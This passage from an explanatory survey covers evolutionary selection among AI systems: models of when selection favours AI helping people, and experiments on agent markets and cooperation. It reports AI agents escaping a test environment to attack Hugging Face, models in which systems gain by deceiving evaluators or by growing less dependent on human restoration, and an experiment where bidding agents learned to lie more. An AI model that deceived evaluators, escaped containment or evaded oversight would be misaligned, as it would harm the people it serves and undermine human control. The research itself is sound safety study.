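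A chatbot whose developer launches every copy and makes every change lacks at least the first and third items on the list. An agent that could rent its own servers, rewrite its own instructions and earn enough to keep running might have all five. The list alone doesn't separate breeding from ferality, because it counts both test scores set by people and evasion as selection pressures. This matters for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own coding agents and keeps the promising ones. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are gradually moving towards an ecosystem scenario, while Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. An auditor would also have to ask whether people could still stop the copying if they disliked the results.

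In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did not make the agents feral as Boudry and Friederich define the term, though a reader commenting on Boudry's second essay argued that the boundary between domesticated and feral had collapsed. The definition depends on who controls reproduction, so a dog that bites a stranger is still domesticated if its owner decides whether it breeds. The agents would have become feral if they had gone on copying themselves where nobody could stop them. If the copies had also varied and passed on their differences, natural selection could have begun without a breeder.

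## Mathematical models of when helping people is favoured

Hendrycks and his critics disagree about whether AI systems that help people will leave more copies than systems that don't. Mathematics can show what the answer depends on, but settling the question also requires measurements. In their model of coexistence, Lo and Zhao start with a case unfavourable to helping, in which helping people reduces an AI system's growth and the system benefits only if people give more support to the systems that helped. They then work out how much help selection would favour.

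### Shocks, restoration and targeting

In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI instance is a unit of computing power, and instances in the same lineage share an inherited policy, as instances of a model family do. In each cycle, an instance takes either an aligned or a self-directed action, neither of which requires intention. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work or maintaining infrastructure, and puts the rest into growth. A self-directed instance puts everything into growth. A lineage passes on f, the probability that one of its instances takes the aligned action, so in a large lineage a fraction f of the instances is aligned in every cycle.

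Most cycles are normal, but with probability p a cycle brings a shock that hits every instance at once, such as a flaw in shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, an instance that people restore leaves hH copies, and the lineage can restore hA copies per instance without human help.

People try to support aligned instances and to withhold support from self-directed ones. The targeting accuracy s is the probability that they get a given instance right. At s = 1/2 they might as well toss a coin. An aligned instance receives support with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, and the difference between the two is r = 2s − 1. People may also pay a reward in normal cycles, which the model expresses as a fraction B of m, the number of copies that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal cycle without any reward. On average, one instance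 then leaves this many copies:

| Action | Normal cycle (probability 1 − p) | Shock (probability p) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | m(1 − c + sB) | s·hH + hA |
| Self-directed | m(1 + (1 − s)B) | (1 − s)·hH + hA |

### Why a mixture grows fastest

A lineage's size after many cycles depends on the product of its growth factors, so a single factor of zero ends the lineage, however many good cycles came before. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and over many cycles the average term in the sum approaches the expected logarithm of growth. The lineage with the highest expected log growth therefore eventually outnumbers any other, by a ratio that grows without limit, even if the other leaves more copies per cycle on average.

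Suppose that shocks come in one cycle out of ten (p = 0.1), helping uses 40% of an instance's resources (c = 0.4), targeting is perfect, and people give no rewards. Suppose also that hH = 1, hA = 0 and m = 1.5. Five lineages that each start at size 1 would fare as follows.

| Aligned share f | Growth in a normal cycle | Growth in a shock | Size after nine normal cycles and one shock |
|---|---|---|---|
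| 0 | × 1.50 | × 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | × 1.44 | × 0.10 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | × 1.35 | × 0.25 | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | × 1.20 | × 0.50 | 2.6 |
| 1 | × 0.90 | × 1 | 0.4 |

The fully self-directed lineage leaves the most copies in an average cycle, but it disappears at the first shock and has only a 12% chance of avoiding one for 20 cycles. The fully aligned lineage survives every shock but shrinks between them. A lineage that is 25% aligned grows a little less than the fully self-directed one, but it has survivors that people will restore.

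This works only because the instances fail together. If they failed independently, a tenth of every lineage would fail in each cycle, and a lineage's growth would be its average: 1.35 for the fully self-directed lineage and 1.24 for the one that is 25% aligned. Selection would then favour giving no help.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. A lineage whose copies all choose the task dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct instead, so a lineage survives by dividing its copies between the two.

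### How much help selection favours

In the simplest case, people reward aligned instances in normal cycles. Measured as fractions of m, an aligned instance gives up c and receives rB more than a self-directed one. If rB is at least c, the aligned instance does at least as well in normal cycles and gets more restoration after shocks, so selection favours full alignment. This condition resembles the rule for helping relatives, with r in place of relatedness. If c is 0.4 and targeting is perfect, a reward of 0.4 is enough. At 90% accuracy B must be 0.5, and at 60% it must be 2, which is twice what an instance normally earns.

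Now suppose that people pay no rewards (B = 0) and only restore instances after shocks. The lineage's expected log growth is

G(f) = p log[(1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

The first term rises with f, because people restore more of the lineage after a shock. The second falls, because help slows growth in normal cycles. G is greatest where a small increase in f adds as much to the first term as it takes from the second:

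p·r·hH / [(1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH] = (1 − p)c / (1 − fc)

Multiplying out and solving for f gives the share that selection favours:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

A result below 0 means no alignment, and a result above 1 means full alignment. The first term is the value of help as insurance, which is high when shocks are frequent and helping takes few resources. The second term, which Lo and Zhao call leakage, is the protection that self-directed instances get through people's mistakes. They call the third term substitution, because a lineage that can restore itself needs people less. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.4, modest changes in accuracy and independence greatly affect the result.

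| Accuracy s | hA/hH | Insurance | Leakage | Substitution | f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 | 0.025 |
| 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.193 | 0.129 | 0 |

Even if lineages can't restore themselves at all, people need to be right more than 82% of the time for selection to favour any help. That threshold rises to about 98% if shocks come once in 100 cycles instead of once in ten. Once a lineage's own capacity to restore itself reaches 28% of the human capacity, f* is zero even if people are always right.

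A reward can have a large effect even when it offsets less than half of the loss from helping. With 90% accuracy and hA/hH at 0.1, adding such a reward, of 0.2 in normal cycles, raises f* from 0.025 to 0.2.

### Benefits that rivals share

In the model, machines' dependence on people isn't enough to favour helping them, although Butler expected it to make machines kind. Suppose one lineage spends 40% of its resources on keeping people healthy, and healthier people buy so much more AI that every lineage's growth factor rises by 50%. In a normal cycle, this raises the helpful lineage's growth factor from 0.6 to 0.9 and its self-directed rival's from 1 to 1.5. The helpful lineage still shrinks by 40% relative to the rival in each cycle, as it would have if the help had done no good. After five normal cycles, its size relative to the rival has fallen by 92%.

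This is why f* is zero at s = 1/2, however generous people are. An AI industry can need healthy, prosperous customers while competition within it removes the systems that contribute to their health and prosperity. Selection favours helping only when the lineage that helps gets a benefit that its rivals don't.

### How human support loses its hold

A lineage can also put resources into learning to restore itself. Suppose each unit of normal growth it gives up adds ζ units to its own restoration capacity. The same unit used to help people yields r·hH/c units of restoration by people, which is 2 if r is 0.8, hH is 1 and c is 0.4. If p is no greater than c, selection favours only helping people while ζ is below 2, and only developing self-restoration once ζ exceeds 2. The favoured amount of help drops to zero as soon as technology raises ζ above 2, although the population would take many cycles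 to follow.

Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without new technology. If people can provide only a fixed total of restoration after each shock, hH falls as the number of instances grows, so hA/hH rises. In the case with 90% accuracy and a ratio of 0.1, selection favours 2.5% help. If the AI population then grows by a quarter, the ratio reaches 0.125 and f* falls to zero. It stays there if AI systems can keep growing without human restoration. Otherwise, shocks keep reducing their numbers, and help may become worthwhile again.

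The amount of dilution depends on what people supply. Engineers' time, electricity and spare hardware run short as systems multiply, but one software patch can repair every copy that needs it. When Lo and Zhao model the growth of both populations together, they treat restoration as such a patch, so it isn't diluted.

### Targeting as a public good

Lo and Zhao suppose that some people check which AI systems help, which puts them at a disadvantage, while the rest support systems at random, so s is the average over both groups. With p = 0.1, c = 0.4 and no self-restoration, s must exceed 82%. More than 64% of people must then check if checkers are always right, and more than 80% if checkers are right nine times out of ten.

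People who never check also benefit from more helpful AI, which makes it what economists call a public good. If they benefit equally, those who check spend effort for no extra benefit, so selection among humans eliminates checking, and the alignment that depended on it disappears too. Checking can survive if the people who do it keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only once enough people check. Below that number, AI systems help too little to justify the effort, so fewer people check and the systems become even less helpful. Above it, checking is worth the effort, so more people do it and the systems become more helpful. Because the benefit grows as AI becomes more important in people's lives, the number of checkers needed falls over time, and the outcome can depend on whether it falls far enough before checking disappears.

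This process is very slow if we take it literally as inheritance among humans. If checking reduced a family line's growth by 1% per generation, the ratio of people who check to people who don't would halve about every 69 generations, or nearly 2,000 years. But free-riding can also spread without genetic inheritance. A company that audits its AI suppliers bears the whole cost, while its competitors also benefit from the better products, and it can cut the audit budget the next year. The model's conclusion therefore seems more plausible for firms and institutions than for family lines, and it gives a reason to pay for evaluation collectively.

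### When the favoured amount is too little

Selection may favour some help without favouring enough. In the model, human population growth has a base rate, to which aligned activity adds and from which self-directed activity subtracts, and both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If β₊ is the benefit of a unit of aligned activity, β₋ is the harm of a unit of self-directed activity and AI's influence has no ceiling, people need an aligned share of more than

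β₋ / (β₊ + β₋)

If a unit of aligned activity does as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm, half of all activity must be aligned for people to break even. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.4, selection favours an aligned share of at most 0.25, so people would be worse off overall even with perfect targeting and fully dependent AI. At f* = 0.025, people would benefit overall only if a unit of aligned activity did more than 39 times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity did harm.

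The outcome then depends on whether AI systems can restore themselves. If they can't, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, each shock reduces the number of AI systems further, and the harm eases before people die out. If they can restore themselves well enough to outgrow people unaided, the human population in the model declines towards zero.

Luck also matters when a larger human population can restore more. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different random shocks. In 52% of them, the favoured share reached the required level within ten human generations and people then prospered. They show one run that went well, in which five shocks in the first human generation held AI numbers down while human capacity grew, and one that went badly, with a single shock.

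Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values for the main quantities, with no rewards and no self-restoration. The favoured share exceeded the required share in 2.4% of them. More accurate targeting raised this to 10.4%, less demanding help to 20.1%, and a normal-cycle reward of 0.2 to 36.4%. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration and had no data to fit them to, so these percentages aren't the odds of human survival. Comparing the remedies is more informative, and suggests that people should show which systems they value before a disaster happens.

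### Which assumptions carry the result

In the model, instances of a lineage fail together because they share weights and infrastructure, but they choose their actions independently. Identical copies may well act alike, however, and Lo and Zhao also consider lineages whose instances always do, so that in any one cycle either all help or none do. Mixing the two behaviours then gives a lineage no protection against risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With p = 0.1, c = 0.4 and no self-restoration, full alignment requires an accuracy above 99%, whereas some alignment among independent instances requires 82%. Even with perfect targeting, a self-restoration capacity of just over 1% of the human one is enough for selection to favour no alignment.

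Independence is more plausible when thousands of customers run a model separately, because identical copies can behave differently when given different requests. But the people who restore the copies must also judge them separately, as customers do when some renew a contract and others cancel. A developer that repairs the whole model at once restores the unhelpful copies along with the helpful ones. Helping would then be favoured only if the decision to repair depended on the lineage's overall record.

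The model also fixes p, the probability of a shock, regardless of what AI systems do. But a coordinated shutdown counts as a shock, and misbehaviour can provoke one. If self-directed lineages bring more shutdowns on themselves, the model understates the advantage of helping. A lineage could also make its own failures rarer, for instance by spreading across more data centres. Halving p to 0.05 halves f* in the best case, from 0.25 to 0.125, and reduces it to zero in the case with 90% accuracy and a ratio of 0.1. Lo and Zhao have no series of past events that match their definition of a shock, so p remains a guess.

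The model's most questionable assumption for today's market is that alignment is purely a cost, since AI companies earn much of their revenue by doing what customers ask. The model can represent paid help as a reward B that may cover the cost, so the insurance formula applies mainly to unpaid help, such as a chatbot advising a lonely user to log off and call a friend. The model also counts all self-directed activity as harmful, even when an instance sells useful software and spends everything it earns on more copies of itself. Anyone applying the model to real products would have to measure both effects.

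### Learning and the speed of change

In the coexistence model, each lineage's habits are fixed, and only the mix of lineages changes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* lets lineages change their own behaviour. Lo and Zhao measure how quickly a population recovers the growth it loses when its environment changes. If an action's chance of success rises from 50% to 80%, a lineage does best when 80% of its members take that action. A lineage that stays at 50% falls about 18% further behind in each cycle.

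Their formulas imply that, in this example, selection alone (Darwinian evolution) removes about 32% of the population's remaining loss per cycle in the long run. With inherited learning that closes 30% of the gap to the best behaviour each cycle (Lamarckian evolution), the figure is 51%. With five self-generated variants to choose from as well (agent-directed evolution), each able to close at most half of the gap, it is about 84%. An unlimited number of variants would raise it only to 88%. Learning is faster than selection here only if it closes more than about 18% of the gap per cycle.

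These speeds are optimistic, because every variant in the model is an improvement and the evaluator always recognises the best one. They still affect how we should interpret the coexistence results. If lineages learned in the same way how much they benefit from helping, they could respond within a few cycles to a loss of human support, and just as quickly to better rewards. Selection among fixed habits took hundreds of cycles in Lo and Zhao's simulations.

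### AI systems that design their successors

Learning in this sense adjusts one habit at a time, but a system that designs its own successor could change everything at once. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program designs its own possible successors, and people control only a program's fitness, by deciding how much computing power it gets.

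In Harris's model, a program's long-run success depends more on its descendants' fitness than on its own. Harris measures this success with a lineage exponent, the geometric mean over many cycles of the average fitness of the program's descendants. For example, if one program has a fitness of 1.5 and its descendants have 0.9, its line shrinks to 0.6 of its original size after ten cycles. If another has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have 1.2, its line grows to 5.2 times its original size. People who fund whichever system performs best today may therefore be choosing a line that does worse in the long run.

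Fitness can fall indefinitely if each program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, because there are no competing variants for selection to act on. Harris proves that this can't happen if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability of producing a locked copy, which reproduces only exact copies of itself. Good designs then can't disappear, and almost the whole population ends up near the highest fitness that the tree of programs can reach. In practice this would mean keeping successful older versions in use as competitors to their successors.

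High fitness benefits people only if fitness reflects what benefits them. Harris considers a case where people allocate computing power according to how useful a system seems, so a system's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving evaluators. If capability can contribute at most 8 points and deception at most 3, fitness reaches its maximum of 11 only when both are at their highest, and under the same two conditions the population converges on that combination. The proof assumes that the two qualities evolve independently and that their contributions add up. If evaluators often caught deception and withdrew support, deception would lower fitness, and the result wouldn't follow.

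Even a small amount of deception could eliminate alignment in Lo and Zhao's model. At 90% accuracy, people restore 90% of aligned instances and 10% of self-directed ones, and with hA/hH at 0.1 selection favours a 2.5% aligned share. If deception raised the restoration rate for self-directed instances to 12% without changing the rate for aligned ones, the same derivation would give an aligned share of zero. Lo and Zhao also find that heavy penalties can favour systems that only look compliant, so punishing suspected offenders isn't a simple remedy.

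Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on well-defined computational tasks, so that there is no human evaluator to deceive. He acknowledges that systems might still exploit flaws in the tests. His proposal is also in tension with Lo and Zhao's result, which requires support to depend on whether a system benefits people. A coding test might leave no evaluator to deceive but still not measure that benefit, in which case s is close to 1/2 and selection favours not helping. The proposal is most convincing where people can specify the benefit they want well enough for a machine to check it.

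His model also leaves out communication between AI systems and the merging of lineages. Developers borrow from rival and older models, as Boudry and Friederich point out, so a good or bad trait could spread between branches that are separate in the model.

### Selection among firms as well as models

Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model omits the organisations through which much of the selection on AI systems takes place. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses a version of the Price equation that counts selection at two levels:

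w̄Δπ̄ = Cov(firm fitness, firm performance) + average within-firm Cov(fitness, performance)

Here π̄ is average performance and w̄ is mean fitness. The first part is selection between firms, and the second is selection among the people and AI agents inside them. The same split works for any trait, including helpfulness, and the two parts can have opposite signs.

Suppose two firms run 100 agents each. Firm X has 80 helpful agents and 20 self-directed ones, while firm Y has 20 helpful agents and 80 self-directed ones. Self-directed agents bring in more money in the short term, so both firms copy them 10% more than helpful agents. But customers prefer firm X, so it grows faster.

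| | Helpful agents before | Helpful agents after one cycle | Total agents after one cycle | Helpful share before | Helpful share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm X | 80 | 96 | 122.4 | 80% | 78.4% |
| Firm Y | 20 | 16 | 86.4 | 20% | 18.5% |
| Both | 100 | 112 | 208.8 | 50% | 53.6% |

Both firms have become less helpful, but the industry as a whole has become more helpful because the more helpful firm grew. Someone who studied only the changes within each firm would wrongly conclude that helpfulness had fallen across the industry.

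The gain doesn't last if nothing else changes. At this rate, self-directed agents become the majority inside firm X after 15 cycles, and once firm Y has dwindled, selection between firms has little effect. Competition between firms can keep favouring helpful AI only if new firms with different habits keep appearing, or if managers stop rewarding the agents that customers dislike. The managers' choices are likely to matter more, because founding and growing a company takes much longer than an AI cycle.

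Harré further divides selection within firms into effects among people, effects among AI agents and effects between the two. In the last case, an employee might be promoted because they work with a high-performing agent, or an agent might stay in use because capable employees rely on it. The parts add up exactly if the unit is a person paired with an agent, with their fitness and performance summed. Like Price's original, the equation is only an accounting rule, so applying it would require records of which agents each firm kept, copied or dropped, and how fast each firm grew.

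## Experiments that put populations of AI agents under selection

In an experiment, researchers can fix the rule that decides which AI systems get copied and then see which traits spread. This is hard with real products, because price, fashion and quality all change at once. The experiments so far use small populations of language-model agents and mostly vary the agents' instructions rather than their weights.

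### Paying for accuracy and charging for words

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of 20 agents answer arithmetic questions for money. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives with every request. In each round, every agent got the same question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer it submitted, right or wrong. The researchers removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation".

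The researchers ran two markets. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and the length of the answer didn't matter. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but an agent paid one unit for each token it wrote (tokens are the short pieces of text that models produce and that developers usually pay for). An agent broke even by getting 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market, or by using 100 tokens per answer in the token market. The founding agents got about 37% right and used about 310 tokens per answer, so on average they lost roughly 210 units a round in either market.

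There was also a neutral condition with no money in it. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen survivors. They ran each condition ten times for 25 rounds, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
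| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Every run of the token market ended at or below every run of the accuracy market on both measures. The accuracy market changed its population with only about 0.74 removals a round, or fewer than 20 over a whole run. The token market removed about two agents a round, and bankruptcies would have continued after the runs ended because the average agent, at 160 tokens per answer, was still losing 60 units a round.

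The agents inherit plain text, so anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts in the accuracy market include "Double-check your calculations" and "Work through each problem step by step", while late prompts in the token market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

### What the neutral runs are for

A language model introduces bias when it rewrites prompts. If Claude tends to add sentences about care and rigour when asked for a variation, accuracy could rise over the rounds even if the market had no effect. In the neutral runs, an agent's success is unrelated to its accuracy or length, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero on average. Any consistent trend in those runs must come from transmission, which here means how the model rewrites prompts.

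Accuracy in the neutral runs rose by 29 points and answers grew by 73 tokens. Neither change was statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for running twelve tests (p = 0.117 and 0.129). This is weak evidence that the rewriting is unbiased, because ten runs can easily miss a real effect and the change in accuracy had a p-value of 0.039 before the correction. The researchers don't rule out a bias either. It is therefore safer to compare the last round of each market with the last round of the neutral runs than to compare the start and end of a market.

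On that comparison, the token market ended 57 points lower in accuracy, with answers 223 tokens shorter, and the accuracy market ended 27 points higher in accuracy. All three differences are significant. The accuracy market also used 60 more tokens per answer, but this could be chance. So selection explains the first three changes, but answers in the accuracy market may have grown partly or wholly because Claude tends to lengthen them anyway.

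If agents were biased towards longer prompts and careful work, the token result would be more impressive, because selection would have had to overcome that bias. The bias would also weaken the accuracy result, since up to half of the 57-point rise could have happened without any market. The true share is probably smaller, because the neutral runs replaced agents more than twice as often as the accuracy market did, so the bias could have had a larger effect in them.

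The neutral runs also provide a baseline for the family trees. In these runs, luck alone reduced 20 founding lineages to an average of 6.7. An average of 5.1 lineages survived in the accuracy market and 1.3 in the token market. In eight of the ten token runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. If the payment rule then changed, such a population would have little existing variety and would depend on new rewrites to produce agents that fit the new rule.

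### Why accuracy fell when nobody priced it

Across all 1,751 agents that answered at least one question, the correlation between accuracy and tokens per answer was 0.82 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). It was nearly the same within each condition, including the neutral one, so it is a property of the model and not of the markets. The likely reason is that Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate thinking mode, so an agent could multiply two five-digit numbers in steps only by writing the steps in its answer, and an agent that answered at once was mostly guessing.

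The token market selected for short answers, and accuracy fell as answers got shorter. Accuracy was thus a correlated trait, like flattery in a market where users choose warmth. An agent with a calculator could be both brief and right, so the same charge per token would probably do it little harm. People who set prices or rewards for AI agents therefore can't predict the damage from those incentives alone, because it also depends on how traits are linked inside the model. The link between length and accuracy in arithmetic is well known. Pilgrim and colleagues point to less obvious links, citing earlier work in which training a model to write insecure code also made it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

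The token market also resembles the worst case in Lo and Zhao's model. Accurate work used up an agent's resources, but right and wrong answers earned the same payment, which amounts to a targeting accuracy of one half. Selection then removed accurate work.

Charging agents for tokens and fining them for each wrong answer might fix this. Based on the last round's averages, an agent from the accuracy market would pay 443 units for its tokens and incur the fine 6% of the time, while an agent from the token market would pay 160 units and incur the fine 90% of the time. The accurate agent would pay less on average if the fine were above about 340 units, though an agent somewhere between the two types might do better than either. The researchers leave mixed pricing to a later experiment.

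Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, deliberately used bankruptcy and copying to improve performance. Their agents bid for the right to take the next step in solving a problem. The winner pays its bid to whichever agent acted before it, and money enters the system when the agents earn a reward from the task. The system removes agents in debt and makes mutated copies of rich ones. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of small, restricted agents improved from 15.9% to 43.9% on average and 57.0% in its best run. The same underlying model working alone without restrictions has a published score of 51.9%, which the average run didn't beat. Raising the agents' rent, or changing the reward in either direction, made the results worse. Some of the improvement came from revising the prompts of bankrupt agents to correct their mistakes, rather than from blind selection. Selection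 favored accuracy here because payment depended on solving the task.

### Agents that knew nothing about the market

The agents in the token market had no way to work out that words cost money and so use fewer of them. Pilgrim and colleagues never told them the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt. The agents got no feedback on their answers and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts also lacked this information, because it saw only the parent's prompt and a request to vary it.

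Any guess Claude made about what an arithmetic service would want would have pushed all three populations in the same direction, because it had the same information in all three conditions. Instead, one population became wordy and accurate and another became terse and wrong. The conditions differed in which prompts the researchers removed and which they copied. An agent whose prompt demanded silence was following its instructions, and neither that agent nor the model that wrote the prompt had any information that silence made a prompt more likely to be copied.

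The experiment helps with one part of the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the terse agents, which cost little and provide nothing useful, resemble the selfish systems Hendrycks describes, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. Selection took only 25 rounds because Claude could already answer briefly or at length. The experiment doesn't show selection creating a new drive, which Boudry expects to take thousands of generations.

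### Generosity passed on as advice

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which the agents did know the rules. Twelve agents played a game in which one player in each pair can give up some of its resources, and the other receives twice that amount. All the agents get richer if they all give, but each does better in the short run by keeping what it has. No two agents met twice, so none could return a favour directly. But a donor could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round and reward a good reputation.

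After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

Cooperation clearly rose on average only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in just three of its five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources in those three runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that if a society's initial generosity is below some threshold, its members will inevitably end up refusing to give to each other. The results fit this explanation, but five runs can't establish a threshold. Resources declined in all five GPT-4o runs, while several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs improved and then collapsed.

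The gap between the Claude and Gemini agents widened when agents could punish one another by giving up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of another agent's. More of the Claude runs then succeeded, and the agents hardly ever punished one another. The Gemini agents punished in 14% of their encounters and left one another with fewer resources.

Selection is one of three things that could have caused the rise in cooperation. Generous agents may have survived more often. The new agents may have reasoned their way to generosity, since they knew the game, their goal and that only the best half would survive. Or Claude may write a more generous strategy whenever someone asks it to modify an existing one. In the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in six generations, which is modest support for selection. New Claude agents were often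 more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't exclude a bias in how the models modify strategies. Runs with randomly chosen survivors, like the neutral runs in the arithmetic experiment, would measure that bias.

### Users who copy their more successful peers

People who delegate work to AI assistants may switch to whatever seems to work for others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who each pick one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and tell it to be either Collective or Selfish. The models wrote strategies for each attitude in advance, as computer code, and each assistant plays one of these. A user can learn which model and attitude a peer uses and how well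 the peer is doing, but not which strategy the peer's assistant plays.

The assistants play three games, all of them anonymous and without communication:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps a unit or puts it in a pot, which doubles and is then shared equally by everyone.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group gives up one unit each to prevent a disaster.
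- In the common pool game, players take a small or a double helping from a stock that regrows, like a forest. If everyone takes double, nothing is left.

After four games, each user looks at one random peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude. The chance of copying is 50% if the two were equally successful, and rises to only 73% if the peer's payoff was higher by the largest possible amount. Small random changes of model and attitude keep the population varied. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs of each game. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

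| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The random changes favour neither attitude, so without selection about half of the users would be Collective in the long run. In small groups, the share of Collective users stays fairly close to half in the public goods and common pool games. In groups of 64, selection clearly favours selfishness in every game.

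Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to competition between groups. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of them, and its members do well enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 is almost never all Collective. But group size also changes a player's return on each unit put into the doubled pot, which is half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The experiment therefore changes both group composition and private return at once. Raising the multiplier in proportion to group size would keep the private return constant and show how much of the collapse comes from grouping alone.

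Selection also favored different models in different games. GPT-5.4 Mini with the Selfish instruction ended up with 65% of users in the large public goods games and 80% in the large collective risk games. The researchers link its success in collective risk to how readily it defects. In the small common pool games, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the two attitudes. Welfare there was high because Gemini's strategies used the resource sustainably in small groups, even when it was instructed to be selfish. The share of users who ask for selfishness is therefore a poor guide to harm unless one also knows how each model responds to the request.

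Two further checks support the finding that group size matters. Having each user play 16 games per generation instead of four made little difference. Stronger imitation of successful peers generally reduced the share of Collective users, but large groups remained riskier than small ones.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, found a more cooperative outcome in populations of just 12 agents. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma 1,000 times against the same opponent. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. More successful types replace less successful ones until one type remains. When aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents started in equal numbers, cooperative agents won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. Neutral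 agents narrowly led in the other two.

Aggression did better when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and one move in ten went wrong by accident. It then took over in 52% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. A type that starts with eight of twelve agents would take over in 67% of runs if all types were equally successful, so in most cases selection was roughly neutral or slightly against aggression.

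The two studies may be compatible. An agent that meets the same partner a thousand times can punish betrayal and reward cooperation, but an anonymous member of a crowd of 64 can't. The studies also differ in population size and in how success spreads, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open which difference matters. The concern is with systems that resemble the crowd, such as thousands of assistants drawing on one overloaded online service.

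### Self-revision and reaction

Some experiments use the language of evolution without selecting among agents. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes reflection, in which a model revises its own instructions, from evolutionary algorithms, which keep an explicit population and select among its members over generations. It warns that reflection is largely self-referential because the same model proposes and judges each change.

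*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied reflection in a competition for contracts. Two bidders try to persuade a client, played by GPT-4o, that they can meet its needs. Each bidder has a private profile of its real abilities, and typically neither can meet those needs. In one case, the cheap developer would miss the deadline and the fast one would exceed the budget. A second copy of GPT-4o compares the bidders' claims with their profiles. After a session, a bidder learns whether it won, reflects on why, and rewrites its own instructions once.

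After the rewrite, all six models won more often and lied in a larger share of their statements. When its instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5 went from winning 6% of contracts to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. Even before the rewrite, the models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions when they had not been given permission to deceive.

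The rise in wins is harder to interpret. Before the rewrite, the two bidders together won at most a fifth of the contracts, even though the client had instructions to name one of them as the winner. Any later success looks large against such a low starting figure.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that rare alternatives can't displace it once nearly everyone uses it. Testing this would require filling a population with deceivers, adding a few honest bidders, and letting the winners multiply, which their experiment didn't do. A more honest strategy can also win. When the instructions for reflection told agents not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation, Gemini won every contract in a sample of ten scenarios, with falsehoods in about 40% of its turns instead of 82%. Strategies from the deceptive path did carry over better to new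 scenarios. Gemini and Qwen again won every time with them, while Qwen's more honest strategy won 67%. But the contest favored deception, because the client could never check a claim or remember who had lied.

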